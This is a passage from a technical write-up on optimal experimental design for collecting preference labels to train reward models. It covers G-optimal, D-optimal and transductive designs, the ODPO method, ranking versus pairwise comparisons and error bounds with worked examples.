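The first factor is the standard error of pair b. The second measures how far θ lies from the centre of the confidence ellipsoid and does not depend on b. For large n, its square has a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom, whose mean is d. The standard error is of order √(d/n) and the second factor is of order √d, so the error on every pair is at most of order d/√n.

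The alternative bounds the error for each of the L target pairs separately. If each pair has a large error with probability at most δ/L, then with probability at least 1 − δ none of them does. For normally distributed errors, this union bound multiplies the standard error by √(2 log(2L/δ)), so the uniform error is of order √(d log L / n). The results below are for 1,000 features, 1.9 million pairs and 95 per cent confidence.

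| Guarantee | Multiple of the standard error | Error with 400,000 labels | Labels for an error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error of each pair | 1 | 0.10 | 400,000 |
| All 1.9 million pairs, union bound | 6.0 | 0.60 | 14.5 million |
| All pairs, ellipsoid | 33 | 3.3 | 430 million |

The union bound is smaller when log L is well below d/2. For 1.9 million pairs, the two bounds are equal at about 24 features, and the ellipsoid bound is smaller with fewer features. The ellipsoid bound also works where the union bound does not apply directly, such as for an infinite target set or for comparisons not specified before the labels were collected.

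Both calculations rely on the normal approximation for large n. For the ellipsoid, *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* gives a result that holds for any number of labels, even if the learner chooses pairs based on earlier labels. With the unweighted matrix plus a small regularisation term, the ellipsoid's squared radius is of order (d log(n/d) + log(1/δ))/κ. Combined with an unweighted D-optimal design, this bounds the error on every pair by a multiple of d√(log(n/d)/(κn)), unless δ is extremely small. This improves on the earlier bound by Zhu and colleagues, which has 1/κ outside the square root.

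The union bound needs a guarantee for a single pair, which Jun and colleagues supply. Suppose that the choice of labelled pairs does not depend on the labels, that m is the number of distinct pairs among them, and that b has length at most 1. Then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|b·(θ̂ − θ)| ≤ 3.5 √(bᵀH⁻¹b / n) · √(log(2(2 + m)/δ)).

The bound depends on the actual reward variance of b, with no factor √d and no separate factor 1/κ. It matches the normal approximation up to constants and the logarithm of m. The second batch of a plug-in design depends on the warm-up answers, so to meet the theorem's condition on the labelled pairs, the developer has to fit the final model to the second batch alone.

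The theorem also has a burn-in condition, which sets a minimum amount of data. Every labelled pair must satisfy

bᵀH⁻¹b / n ≤ 1/γ(d), where γ(d) = d + log(6(2 + m)/δ).

The proof approximates the logistic curve by its slope at the true gap, which works only if the estimated gaps are already close to the true ones. The constant in the printed condition makes the condition too weak, because a lemma in the proof requires variances about 35 times smaller. Zhao and Jun (2026) restate the theorem in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* with γ(d) = 64(d log 6 + log((2 + m)/δ)) and with 2.4 in place of 3.5.

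In the best case, with all gaps near zero, the restated condition requires n ≥ 4dγ(d). For 1,000 features this is about 460 million labels, so the theorem covers neither the calculation with 400,000 labels nor the one with 14.5 million. The true requirement may be far lower. In experiments, Jun and colleagues found that the variance of the labelled pairs had to stay below some constant, but found no case in which it had to be as small as 1/d. With 400,000 labels, the variance is 0.01. The union-bound figures in the table are therefore plausible for 1,000 features, but not proved.

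Large gaps make the burn-in longer. In general, the condition holds once the smallest eigenvalue of Σ bᵢbᵢᵀ is of order d/κ, whereas an earlier theorem by Li, Lu and Zhou (2017) required d²/κ⁴. Some dependence on κ is unavoidable, because labels that are almost certain in advance provide almost no information. Jun and colleagues construct problems with yes-or-no labels in which the number of labels any method needs to reliably find the best option grows almost in proportion to 1/κ, and exponentially in the number of features.

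### The ODPO method and its guarantees

Scheid and colleagues turn the unweighted design into a procedure for reward modelling, which they call ODPO (Optimal Design for Preference Optimization). ODPO first uses the Frank–Wolfe algorithm to compute a design whose value is within a factor 1 + ε of the optimal value d. It then puts ⌈nλⱼ⌉ copies of pair j into the dataset, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and sends the whole dataset to annotators in one batch. Finally, it fits θ to the labels by regularised maximum likelihood and projects the estimate onto the unit ball.

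They judge the result by its simple regret. For each prompt, the reward model picks the response with the highest estimated reward. The regret is the true reward of the best response minus that of the chosen one, on the prompt where this difference is largest. A uniform error bound over pairs controls it directly. Let b* be the feature difference between the best response and the chosen one. The model preferred the chosen response, so θ̂·b* ≤ 0, and therefore

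θ·b* ≤ (θ − θ̂)·b*.

The regret is at most the reward error on one pair. We don't know in advance which pair, but it belongs to the query set Q, so a bound on the reward error that holds for every pair in Q also bounds the regret.

Scheid and colleagues assume that all feature vectors and θ lie in the unit ball. Gaps then cannot exceed 2, and every weight is at least 0.1. This rules out any pair on which more than 88 per cent of annotators would agree, which is restrictive for real preference data. Under this assumption, and with at least d² labels, their Theorem 1 follows the ellipsoid route. With probability at least 1 − δ, the regret is at most

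20(1 + ε) √(d/n) · [√(2 log(1/δ) + d log(ρ^(1−1/d) + 4n/(dρ^(1/d)))) + √ρ],

where ρ is the strength of the regularisation. The factor 20 is 1/0.1, from the smallest weight, times 2, from the projection. Corollary 1 sets ε = 1/2 and ρ = 1/d and bounds the expected regret by

30 · (d + 2)/√n · √(log((4n + 1)/d^(1−1/d))) + 31/√n.

Their Theorem 3 gives a lower bound for every possible method. For d ≥ 16 and n ≥ d² labels (the paper writes T for the number of labels), there are features and a θ for which the regret is at least

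d · e⁻⁵ / (4√n).

In the proof, the response features take every combination of values ±1/√d, and each entry of θ is ±√(d/n). These entries are so small that any method using n labels has a constant chance of getting each sign wrong, and the small losses add up over the d features.

The upper and lower bounds both scale as d/√n, apart from a logarithm, so Scheid and colleagues describe their method as close to optimal. But the constant is about 0.0017 in the lower bound and 30 in the upper bound, nearly 18,000 times as large, before the logarithm is included. The number of labels needed for a given error grows with the square of the constant, so the bounds leave that number uncertain by a factor of about 300 million. Regret cannot exceed 2 under their assumptions, and with 1,000 features the bound in Corollary 1 falls below 2 only after about 3.7 billion labels. The normal approximation is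 more useful to a developer setting a label budget.

The lower bound also relies on an extreme pool of 2ᵈ different responses, for which log L is of order d and the union bound is no better than the ellipsoid bound. A pool with 20 responses per prompt has far fewer pairs, so an error of order √(d log L / n) there does not contradict the theorem. Scheid and colleagues have shown that an error of order d/√n is unavoidable for the hardest pools, but they have not shown this for typical ones. Their guarantee covers only the pool, and they prove that no method can offer one for arbitrary prompts that arrive later.

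### Rounding to whole labels

These guarantees all assume that each pair gets at least its planned share of the labels, but nλⱼ is rarely a whole number. Landolt and colleagues reserve d(d+1)/2 labels because an optimal design can need up to that many pairs. If the design includes only s different pairs, a reserve of s labels is enough, and no variance grows by more than a factor of n/(n − s).

The increase in variance therefore depends on how many pairs the design spreads its labels over. With 400,000 labels, the variance rises by at most 0.25 per cent for a design on 1,000 pairs and at most 33 per cent for one on 100,000 pairs. With d = 1,000 features, d(d+1)/2 is 500,500, which is more than the number of labels, so the rule fails if the design actually uses that many pairs.

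Rounding does not require knowing θ. If every pair gets at least a fraction 1/(1 + ε) of its planned labels, the information matrix is at least that fraction of its planned value under any weights. Jun and colleagues rely on this when they apply the rounding rules of Fiez and colleagues to logistic labels.

ODPO rounds up without setting aside labels for rounding. This preserves the planned variance, but the total can exceed n by as many labels as there are pairs in the design. As published, the algorithm also starts Frank–Wolfe with equal shares on all pairs in the pool. Each step shrinks these shares but never sets them to zero, so rounding up would send all 1.9 million pairs to annotators at least once. Developers who use the method should first drop the pairs with negligible shares, rescale the rest, and check the largest prediction variance again.

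## Designs that choose responses, prompts or lists

The designs so far could give any pair any share of the labels, but many labelling pipelines do not allow this. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the usual data model for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. The pipeline draws a prompt, then samples two responses independently from one policy π, which gives each possible response a probability. With 20 possible responses, these 20 probabilities determine the shares of all 190 pairs.

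Other pipelines show annotators a whole list of responses and ask them to rank the list or score each response. Nectar, a dataset that Mukherjee and colleagues use, has seven answers to each of 183,000 questions. Seven answers form 21 pairs, and a developer who is interested in only one pair still pays for a ranking of all seven answers.

### Two independent draws

Take a single prompt. Let φ̄ be the mean feature vector under π, and let

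V(π) = E[(φ(y) − φ̄)(φ(y) − φ̄)ᵀ]

be the covariance matrix of the features. The covariance of a difference between two independent draws is the sum of their covariances, and the difference has mean zero. The design matrix is therefore

M = E[bbᵀ] = 2V(π),

and the prediction variance of a pair is ½ bᵀV(π)⁻¹b.

Let c(y) = φ(y) − φ̄ be the centred features of a single response, and call c(y)ᵀV(π)⁻¹c(y) its centred variance. The average centred variance under π is d, by the trace identity from the proof of the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem, so the largest is at least d. Kim and colleagues prove that some π attains this bound. They add a constant entry 1 to every feature vector, which gives d + 1 features, and apply the theorem. Under the resulting design, the largest variance of the extended vectors (1, φ(y)) is d + 1. Inverting the extended matrix in blocks shows that each response's extended vector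 has variance 1 plus the response's centred variance, so the largest centred variance is d. The extended matrix has the same determinant as V(π), so a developer can find the design by maximising det V(π).

The feature difference of two responses is b = c(y) − c(y′), and its squared length is at most twice the sum of the squared lengths of c(y) and c(y′). Hence bᵀV(π)⁻¹b ≤ 2d + 2d, and the prediction variance of every pair is at most 2d. A design that can choose pairs freely achieves d, so for one prompt, independent sampling needs at most twice as many labels as that design.

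In the example with responses A, B and C, sampling each with probability 1/3 gives every response a centred variance of 2, which is optimal. The prediction variance of every pair is 3, compared with 2 when the developer labels the three pairs equally often. It is higher because a third of the draws pick the same response twice and yield no information, which makes the design matrix two thirds of the one for equal labelling. For K responses with independent features, the variance is K instead of K − 1, or 20 instead of 19 with 20 responses. A developer can bring it back to K − 1 by discarding repeated draws before they reach annotators.

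Discarding repeats does not always help this much. Suppose 20 responses form ten opposite pairs, with feature vectors eᵢ and −eᵢ, where the eᵢ are the unit vectors in d = 10 dimensions. By symmetry, uniform sampling is the best choice of π, and it gives an opposite pair a prediction variance of 2d = 20. Discarding repeats lowers this to 19, while a design that labels only the ten opposite pairs lowers it to 10. Independent sampling uses most of the labels on comparisons between different features, which have shorter feature differences, and no choice of π can prevent this.

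### Many prompts

With many prompts, the pipeline picks prompt x with probability μ(x) and then draws two responses from π(·|x). The design matrix is twice the average over prompts of the within-prompt covariance matrix V(x). Differences in mean response between prompts do not contribute, because annotators never compare responses across prompts.

Kim and colleagues construct what they call a preferential G-optimal design for this setting, on which they also build a guarantee for training in two rounds. The construction has four steps:

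1. For each prompt, compute the response probabilities π(·|x) that bring the largest centred variance within that prompt down to d.
2. Subtract the prompt's mean feature vector under these probabilities from the features of each response, which gives c(x,y).
3. Compute an ordinary G-optimal design over all combinations of prompt and response, with the vectors c(x,y) in place of feature differences. Its largest variance is d.
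4. Keep only the total share μ(x) that this global design gives each prompt, and draw both responses from the probabilities in step 1.

Step 4 discards the global design's choice of responses because that design assumes annotators can measure each c(x,y) on its own, when in fact they compare two responses. If the global design put a prompt's whole share on one response, two independent draws would always return that response, and comparing it with itself would give no information. The probabilities from step 1 guarantee that the two draws vary in every direction available for that prompt.

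The resulting centred variance is at most d² for every prompt and response. The proof uses the fact that cᵀN⁻¹c ≤ d holds exactly when dN − ccᵀ has no negative eigenvalues. By step 1, this is true of N = V(x) for every response to prompt x. Averaging over the global design turns the matrices ccᵀ into its design matrix G and the matrices V(x) into their average V under μ. So V is at least G/d, and

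cᵀV⁻¹c ≤ d · cᵀG⁻¹c ≤ d · d.

For pairs, the argument used for a single prompt doubles this figure from d² to 2d². With d = 1,000 features, 2d² is two million, compared with 1,000 when pairs can be chosen freely.

The extra factor d comes from step 1. Each prompt's design spreads its weight over all the directions in which that prompt's responses differ, including those where another prompt would provide much better information. Kim and colleagues leave open whether better prompt shares μ could reduce d² to the order of d.

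A small example shows that prompt shares alone cannot do this in general. Take two features and two prompts. The responses to prompt 1 have feature vectors ±e₁ and ±δe₂, and those to prompt 2 have ±δe₁ and ±e₂, where δ is tiny. Optimal designs do not depend on the units of the features, so each prompt's own design gives all four responses probability 1/4, and half of its draws go to responses with tiny feature vectors. By symmetry, equal prompt shares are best. The average covariance matrix is then (1 + δ²)/4 times the identity, and the centred variance of e₁ approaches 4 = d² as δ shrinks. With d features and d prompts, the same construction gives a variance that approaches d² for every d.

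The remedy is to choose prompts and responses together. In the example, prompt 1 should use only ±e₁ and prompt 2 only ±e₂.

| What the developer chooses | Largest prediction variance of a pair | With 20 features |
|---|---|---|
| The share of every pair | d | 20 |
| Prompt shares and response probabilities together | 2d | 40 |
| Prompt shares only, with each prompt's own design | close to 2d² | close to 800 |

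The bound of 2d for a joint choice holds for any pool. The main step in the proof is a lemma in the appendix by Kim and colleagues, which shows that V is concave: mixing two sampling schemes gives a covariance matrix at least as large as the same mixture of their matrices. Suppose V maximises log det V over all joint distributions of prompts and responses, and a small share of the sampling is then moved to a scheme that draws the two responses of one pair with probability 1/2 each. That scheme has covariance bbᵀ/4. If ¼ bᵀV⁻¹b were above d, then by concavity this shift would raise the log-determinant, which is impossible at the maximum. So the pair's prediction variance, ½ bᵀV⁻¹b, is at most 2d.

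The same problem arose earlier in research on linear bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and observes a noisy reward. Ruan, Yang and Zhou (2020), in *Linear Bandits with Limited Adaptivity and Learning Distributional Optimal Design*, study sets of options that arrive at random. Using each set's own G-optimal design gives a bound of d². They reduce this to order d log d with a mixed rule. Half of the time the rule follows the set's own design, and otherwise it picks the option with the largest variance under one of several stored matrices, which come from a simulated pass through many sets. They note in a footnote that further techniques reduce the bound to order d.

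Ruan and colleagues' criterion is weaker than the one for reward models above, because it averages the largest variance in each set over the sets. A prompt that arrives once in 1,000 draws could have a largest variance up to 1,000 times that average. However, their rule applies to unseen sets, and they show how to learn it from a number of sample sets that is polynomial in d. Optimising the rule directly on the sample sets can require far more of them, so their algorithm first removes sets that contain rarely explored directions.

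### What the computation costs

The preferential design requires a separate optimisation for every prompt before the global one. Kim and colleagues note that the Frank–Wolfe algorithm quickly solves each problem to within a constant factor of the optimum, but they leave to future work whether it is possible to avoid processing every prompt. The example with 10,000 prompts and 20 responses each requires 10,000 small problems and one global problem with 200,000 vectors, still fewer vectors than the 1.9 million pairs.

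For a pool of this kind, uniform sampling is usually the optimal design for each prompt, because the features of twenty responses will be independent in most cases when the hidden state has 4,096 entries. Only the prompt shares then remain to be computed. The guarantee also improves. Twenty responses span at most 19 dimensions, so 19 replaces the first factor d in the proof. The centred variance is then at most 19d and the variance of any pair at most 38d, which is much less than 2d² but still far above the 2d of the joint design.

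### Lists of responses

When annotators judge whole lists, the design λ gives each list i a share λᵢ. Mukherjee and colleagues represent a list by a matrix Aᵢ with one column for each vector that the feedback helps to measure. The design matrix is

M(λ) = Σᵢ λᵢAᵢAᵢᵀ,

and the criterion is the largest value over all lists of

trace(AᵢᵀM(λ)⁻¹Aᵢ),

which is the sum of the variances of the columns. If the columns of all lists together span d dimensions, their matrix Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem states that the following are equivalent:

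- λ minimises the largest total variance of a list.
- λ maximises log det M(λ).
- The largest total variance of a list is exactly d.

As with pairs, some optimal design uses at most d(d+1)/2 lists. The earlier proof still works because the slope of log det M as labels move to list i is now the list's total variance minus d. Statisticians already knew the condition in this trace form. *Optimal Designs for Copula Models* (2014) proves a version for models with several outcomes per observation and attributes it to Silvey (1980) and to Heise and Myers (1996).

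If annotators score each response numerically, the columns are the feature vectors of the responses, and the design minimises the summed variance of the predicted rewards on the worst list. If they rank the responses, the columns are the feature differences of all K(K−1)/2 pairs in the list, and the design minimises the summed prediction variance of those pairs.

To illustrate how different the two designs can be, suppose annotators see lists of two responses drawn from A, B and C, whose features are (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1).

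| List | Share, ranking | Total variance, ranking | Share, scores | Total variance, scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A and C | 1/3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| B and C | 1/3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

With scores, the design assigns all the labels to B and C. The linear model already fixes the reward of A at zero, so scoring A adds no information, while each judgement of B and C measures both unknown weights. This allocation would fail with rankings, because comparing B with C does not show whether either is better than A.

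For longer lists, the design that minimizes the largest total variance of any list may not minimize the largest variance of any pair. Suppose three responses to one prompt have the values 0, 1 and 2 on the first feature and zero on the second, while three responses to another prompt have zero on the first feature and 0, 1 and 1 on the second. That design ranks both lists equally often, which gives each a total of 2. The largest pair variance is then 1.33 in the first list and 1 in the second. Giving the first list 4/7 of the rankings would lower the largest pair variance to 1.17, but raise the second list's total above 2.

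The discrepancy is limited because the difference between two responses equals the sum of their differences via any third response in the list. If the pair has variance v, the two pairs linking it to a given third response have a combined variance of at least v/2. There are K − 2 possible third responses, so the list's total variance is at least vK/2, and v is at most 2d/K. The three-response list in the example reaches this limit.

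The matrix theorem also improves the choice of prompts. If the pipeline samples uniformly from K responses per prompt, each prompt is equivalent to a list of all its pairs, up to a constant factor. Prompt shares that maximise the determinant then guarantee a prediction variance of at most Kd for every pair. With 20 responses this is 20d, compared with 38d for the shares from the preferential design.

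### How much a ranking is worth

The list matrix counts every pair once, but a ranking of K responses carries less information than K(K−1)/2 separate comparisons. In the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to rankings, the annotator picks the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. Each pick has a probability proportional to the exponential of the reward. When m equally good responses remain, the next pick carries information (1/m²) Σ bbᵀ, where the sum runs over the pairs among them. Adding up the picks, and averaging over which responses remain at each stage, gives a ranking the information of

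2(K − 1 − ½ − … − 1/K)

separate comparisons, spread evenly over the pairs. For K = 2 this is 1, as it should be. A ranking of seven responses contains 21 pairs but is worth only 8.8 comparisons. With n such rankings, the variance averages about 0.45d/n over the pairs of a labelled list, compared with 4d/n for n single comparisons. The guarantee for the worst pair improves much less, to 2.7d/n. A developer should therefore pay for rankings of seven if one costs well under 8.8 times as much as a comparison and average accuracy is the aim. For the worst-case guarantee, the break-even price is only about 1.5 comparisons.

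These figures assume equal rewards. Otherwise the information in a ranking depends on θ, and Mukherjee and colleagues replace the unknown terms with a lower bound, which plays much the same role as the constant κ for pairs. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the summed squared error on the worst list is of order (d² + d log(1/δ))/n for scores. The bound for rankings has an additional factor of K⁶, which grows about 1,800-fold between K = 2 and K = 7. It therefore cannot be used to show that longer lists help. They say the dependence on K may not be tight, as the calculation above also suggests.

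Mukherjee and colleagues also bound how often the fitted model puts two responses in the wrong order. If the noise in the scores has a variance of about 1, the probability for a pair with gap Δ is at most 2 exp(−Δ²n/(8d)). With 100 features and 20,000 scored lists, this is 0.4 per cent for a gap of 0.5, but for a gap of 0.1 the bound exceeds 1 and is uninformative. Close pairs need far more precision than pairs with large gaps, but the G-criterion weights all pairs alike. They accordingly note that their designs may not be optimal for ranking.

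### Choosing which responses go into a list

Mukherjee and colleagues take the lists as given, whereas Thekumparampil and colleagues let the developer choose which K of a prompt's N responses annotators see. Every subset of size K is then a possible list. Choosing 5 of 20 responses gives 15,504 lists per prompt, or about 155 million for 10,000 prompts. Choosing 5 of 100 gives about 750 billion lists for the same number of prompts.

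The standard Frank–Wolfe algorithm would have to scan every list at every step. DopeWolfe draws a random sample of lists and moves labels to the one with the largest total variance in the sample. It computes the variance of each pair once and adds up the variances for each list, and it updates the inverse of the design matrix instead of recomputing it. For 155 million lists, scanning every total is still practical, so a developer can verify that the largest is close to d. For 750 billion, that check takes much more computation.

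## Transductive designs for pairs other than those labelled

The designs so far control the prediction variance on the pairs that annotators could label, but a developer may need accurate predictions on fewer pairs, or on different ones. For a query set Q and a target set T, Fiez and colleagues define

ρ(T) = min over designs λ on Q of max over t in T of tᵀM(λ)⁻¹t.

ρ(T) is the smallest worst-case prediction variance over T that any allocation of labels can achieve, and a transductive design is an allocation that achieves it. If T = Q and Q spans all d dimensions, then ρ(T) = d by the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem.

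Dropping target pairs or adding pairs to the query set can never raise ρ(T). For two target sets,

ρ(T₁ ∪ T₂) ≤ ρ(T₁) + ρ(T₂),

because a developer can split the labels between the two optimal designs in proportion to ρ(T₁) and ρ(T₂), and a share s of the labels multiplies a variance by at most 1/s. The labelled pairs need not be in T at all. In drug discovery, as Fiez and colleagues point out, researchers may test doses that are too dangerous for patients because the results help to predict the effect of safe ones.

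### From average to worst-case variance

The name comes from *Active Learning via Transductive Experimental Design* (Yu, Bi and Tresp, 2006). Yu, Bi and Tresp objected that classical criteria such as A-optimality measure the error in θ, although users care about predictions on test points, which are often known in advance. Their criterion is the average prediction variance over the test points, not the largest. The test points can differ from the candidates for labelling, but for simplicity they assume the two sets are the same.

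In one experiment, they classified newsgroup posts by topic. With ten labelled posts chosen by their transductive method, the classifier ranked a post on the topic above one off the topic 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 77.0 per cent for ten random posts. A-optimal design did worse than random choice, which they attribute to the clusters in the data, because it selects untypical posts at the edges. In another experiment, they chose films for a questionnaire about users' tastes. Both designs beat random choice and did about equally well.

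In the earlier example, where 999 of 1,000 pairs share a feature difference, the design with the smallest average variance gives the last pair 3 per cent of the labels. The average variance is then 1.06, but for the last pair the variance is 32.6, compared with 2 under the worst-case design.

In *Best-Arm Identification in Linear Bandits*, Soare, Lazaric and Munos (2014) replaced the average with the maximum. In their setting, a learner measures single items with noise to find the best one. Their XY-allocation minimises the largest variance over all differences between two items, and they describe it as a transductive variant of G-optimal design. Fiez and colleagues then separated the items the learner can measure from those it chooses between.

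Statisticians had already studied special cases. According to *Gradient flow for finding E-optimal designs* (2026), Murty studied the case where T is the set of unit vectors in 1971, minimising the largest variance of any single coefficient. *Optimal Polynomial Prediction Measures and Extremal Polynomial Growth* (2019) treats prediction at one point outside the region where measurements are possible.

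### Scores for single responses

If annotators score single responses instead of comparing pairs, a G-optimal design on the feature vectors φ keeps the variance of every predicted reward to at most d. The standard error of a difference is at most the sum of the two standard errors, so the variance of any predicted difference is at most 4d.

This bound does not account for the errors that the two predictions share. Soare and colleagues give the example of two items with features (1,0) and (1−ε,0). If the learner measures only the first, the variance of its predicted reward is 1, but the variance of the difference between the two predictions is ε², because both depend on the same estimated weight. Fiez and colleagues call the G-optimal design "woefully loose" because it does not use the differences.

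Soare and colleagues say that the XY-allocation can be arbitrarily better. In both examples in their appendix, however, the two criteria select the same design, so the examples only show that the bound is loose. When T contains all differences between the scored responses, the G-optimal design is in fact never far from the best. Let φ̄ be the average feature vector under some design, and draw two responses independently from that design. Their difference has an average variance of

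2d − 2φ̄ᵀM⁻¹φ̄ ≥ 2d − 2.

The inequality holds because M − φ̄φ̄ᵀ is a covariance matrix and so has no negative eigenvalues, so no design can bring the largest variance below 2(d − 1). The G-optimal design guarantees at most 4d, so for large d it needs at most about twice as many labels as the XY-allocation.

The G-optimal design can do much worse when T contains only some of the differences, such as those between responses to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt has two responses, with features 0 and e₁, the first unit vector. For each of d − 1 other prompts, all responses have the same feature vector, e₂ for the first prompt, e₃ for the next, and so on. The G-optimal design spreads the scores evenly over the d directions, so the only non-zero difference within a prompt, e₁, has variance d. Scoring only the response with features e₁ reduces the variance to 1.

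When annotators compare pairs, the query vectors are already differences, so this problem does not arise. A G-optimal design on Q is then right for predicting the pairs in Q, and a transductive design is useful only when T differs from Q.

### What replaces the Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem

Every prediction variance tᵀM(λ)⁻¹t is a convex function of the shares, and so is the largest of them. Finding a transductive design is therefore still a convex problem, and every local minimum is global. But the optimal value is no longer known to be d, and maximising the determinant no longer solves the problem. In the running example, suppose the developer only needs to compare A with B and A with C. Labelling all three pairs equally maximises the determinant and gives both targets a variance of 2. Shares of about 0.42, 0.42 and 0.15 for b₁, b₂ and b₃ reduce both variances to 1.87.

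To recognise an optimal design, consider what happens when a small share α of the labels moves to pair b. The prediction variance of a target t then changes at the rate

tᵀM⁻¹t − (bᵀM⁻¹t)².

The first term is the loss from giving the old labels less weight. The second is the gain, and it is large if the prediction errors for b and t are strongly correlated. With several target pairs, a move may improve one prediction and worsen another, so the condition has to weigh them against each other. Let g be the largest prediction variance over T under a design λ with an invertible matrix M. The design is optimal if and only if there are non-negative weights μₜ that sum to 1, are zero except on target pairs with variance g, and satisfy

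Σₜ μₜ (bᵀM⁻¹t)² ≤ g for every b in Q.

To see that the condition is sufficient, let η be any other design. As labels move from λ towards η, the weighted average of the target variances starts at g with a slope of

g − Σⱼ ηⱼ Σₜ μₜ (bⱼᵀM⁻¹t)²,

which is at least zero. The weighted average is convex along the path, so it never falls below g, and the largest variance is at least as large as the average. Conversely, if no such weights exist, the minimax theorem of game theory implies that some reallocation of labels lowers the variance of all the worst target pairs at once.

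*Power-optimal allocation in multi-arm cluster randomized trials* (2026) attributes a general condition of this kind to Müller and Pázman (1998) and uses it to confirm that equal allocation is best for comparing every pair of treatments when the treatment groups are alike. In the example with A as the baseline, a weight of ½ on each target makes the sum 1.87 for all three pairs in Q, which proves that the design is optimal.

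The Kiefer–Wolfowitz theorem is the special case in which T = Q and the weights μ equal the design λ. The sum then becomes bᵀM⁻¹b, and the condition is that no prediction variance exceeds d. In general, the developer has to find the weights together with the design. *Optimal designs for comparing curves* (2014) describes the same difficulty for another worst-case criterion and computes the weights and the design numerically.

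The weights also connect the maximum variance to the average that Yu and colleagues use. A worst-case design minimises a weighted average of the target variances, using the weights that make this minimum as large as possible. In the example with 1,000 pairs, the last pair gets half of the weight.

For any given θ, the minimax design for Bradley–Terry labels is also a transductive design, with the rescaled vectors √w(b) · b as its query set and the original vectors b as its target set. In the earlier example with two orthogonal pairs and label weights of 0.25 and 0.05, the condition holds with μ = 1/6 and 5/6, respectively.

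A developer can no longer judge a design by dividing its largest variance by d. But any weights μ give a lower bound, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

ρ(T) ≥ (Σₜ μₜ tᵀM⁻¹t)² / maxᵦ Σₜ μₜ (bᵀM⁻¹t)²,

where the maximum runs over all b in Q. For equal labelling in the running example, with A as the baseline and weights of ½, the bound is 2²/2.5 = 1.6. So equal labelling needs at most 25 per cent more labels than the optimal design. The true figure is 7 per cent.

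### The cost of one target pair

When T contains a single pair t, the optimal value has an exact formula. Take the convex hull of Q and −Q, which is the set of all weighted averages of the feature differences and their negatives. Let γ(t) be the largest factor by which t can be multiplied and still lie in this hull. Then

ρ({t}) = 1/γ(t)².

This is Elfving's theorem. To see why it holds, write t as a combination Σ cⱼbⱼ of pairs that annotators can label. The predicted reward difference for t can then be built from separate estimates for the pairs bⱼ. Its variance is proportional to

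Σ cⱼ²/λⱼ ≥ (Σ |cⱼ|)²,

with equality when each share λⱼ is proportional to |cⱼ|. The developer should therefore choose the combination with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients, and by the definition of the hull this sum is 1/γ(t). Least squares has the smallest variance of all unbiased linear estimates, so it attains this value and no design can improve on it. Finding the combination is a linear programme, and some optimal solution uses at most d pairs. *Optimal designs which are efficient for lack of fit tests* applies the theorem to a single coefficient of a regression model.

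If only the comparison of B with A matters and annotators can make it directly, it should get all the labels, and the variance is 1. If they can only compare C with A and B with C, the developer has to estimate it from b₁ = b₂ + b₃. Both coefficients are 1, so each pair gets half of the labels, and the variance is (1 + 1)² = 4.

Targeting a single pair saves more labels as the number of responses grows. For K responses with independent features, predicting all pairs to a given variance takes K − 1 times as many labels as predicting one pair, or 19 times as many with 20 responses. If annotators cannot compare the two target responses directly, the number of labels needed grows with the square of the number of comparisons in the shortest chain between them. A chain of three comparisons takes 9 times as many labels as a direct comparison, because each comparison gets a third of the labels, which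 triples its variance, and the three variances add up.

### Several target pairs

For a larger target set, let γ be the largest factor by which all of T can be scaled and still fit in the convex hull of Q and −Q. Fiez and colleagues prove that

ρ(T) ≤ d/γ².

The proof uses the D-optimal design on Q, under which no pair in Q has prediction variance above d. The prediction variance is a convex function of the feature difference, so its maximum over the hull occurs at a corner, and every corner is a pair in Q or its negative. Each scaled target γt therefore has variance at most d, so t has variance at most d/γ².

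The D-optimal design thus satisfies the bound without knowledge of T. T also contains a pair for which ρ would be 1/γ² if it were the only target, so ρ(T) ≥ 1/γ². A developer who ignores the target set therefore needs at most d times as many labels as one who designs for it. The factor is exactly d when there are K independent responses and one target pair. Fiez and colleagues also give a lower bound based on the lengths of the vectors. As printed, it divides by the length of the longest query vector where it should divide by the square of that length, and the corrected bound is never stronger than 1/γ².

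The factor d in the upper bound can also be replaced by k, the number of dimensions that the target set spans. If annotators could label any point of the hull, a G-optimal design on the part of the hull within the span of T would give each scaled target a variance of at most k. Every point in that design is a weighted average of feature differences in Q and their negatives. Dividing the point's labels among those pairs in proportion to the weights maintains or increases the information in every direction, so the variances are still at most k. For targets that span 10 dimensions, the bound is 10/γ², even if the reward model has 4,096 features.

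In the running example, the features span two dimensions, and the results for different target sets are as follows.

| Pairs to predict | Pairs annotators can label | γ | Bound k/γ² | ρ(T) | Shares of b₁, b₂, b₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | All three | 1 | 2 | 2 | ⅓, ⅓, ⅓ |
| A against B and A against C | All three | 1 | 2 | 1.87 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.15 |
| B against A | All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
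| B against A | C against A and B against C | ½ | 4 | 4 | 0, ½, ½ |
| All three | B against A and C against A | ½ | 8 | 4 | ½, ½, 0 |

The second row looks like a small gain for dropping one of three targets, but the gain grows with the number of responses. For one baseline and K − 1 other responses with independent features, symmetry reduces the problem to choosing a single share, and the optimal value is

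(K − 2 + √K)² / (2(K − 1)).

With 20 responses this is 13.3, compared with 19 for predicting all pairs. Labelling only the 19 target pairs would also give 19. The optimal design puts 62 per cent of the labels on comparisons among the 19 responses other than the baseline, although the developer does not need to predict any of those comparisons. These labels link the responses to one another, so comparing one response with the baseline also helps to estimate how the other 18 compare with it.

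With Bradley–Terry labels, the reward variance of every target pair is at most ρ(T)/κ, where κ is the smallest weight among the labelled pairs. This bound does not depend on the reward gaps of the target pairs, so a large gap in a target pair does not loosen it as long as that pair is not labelled.

### Computing a transductive design

The Frank–Wolfe algorithm for G-optimal designs moves labels to the pair with the largest prediction variance. Fiez and colleagues adapt this rule to a general target set by moving labels to the pair b with the largest (bᵀM⁻¹t)² for any single target t. *Gamification of Pure Exploration for Linear Bandits* (Degenne, Ménard and colleagues, 2020) gives a three-item instance on which the adapted rule does not converge to the optimal design.

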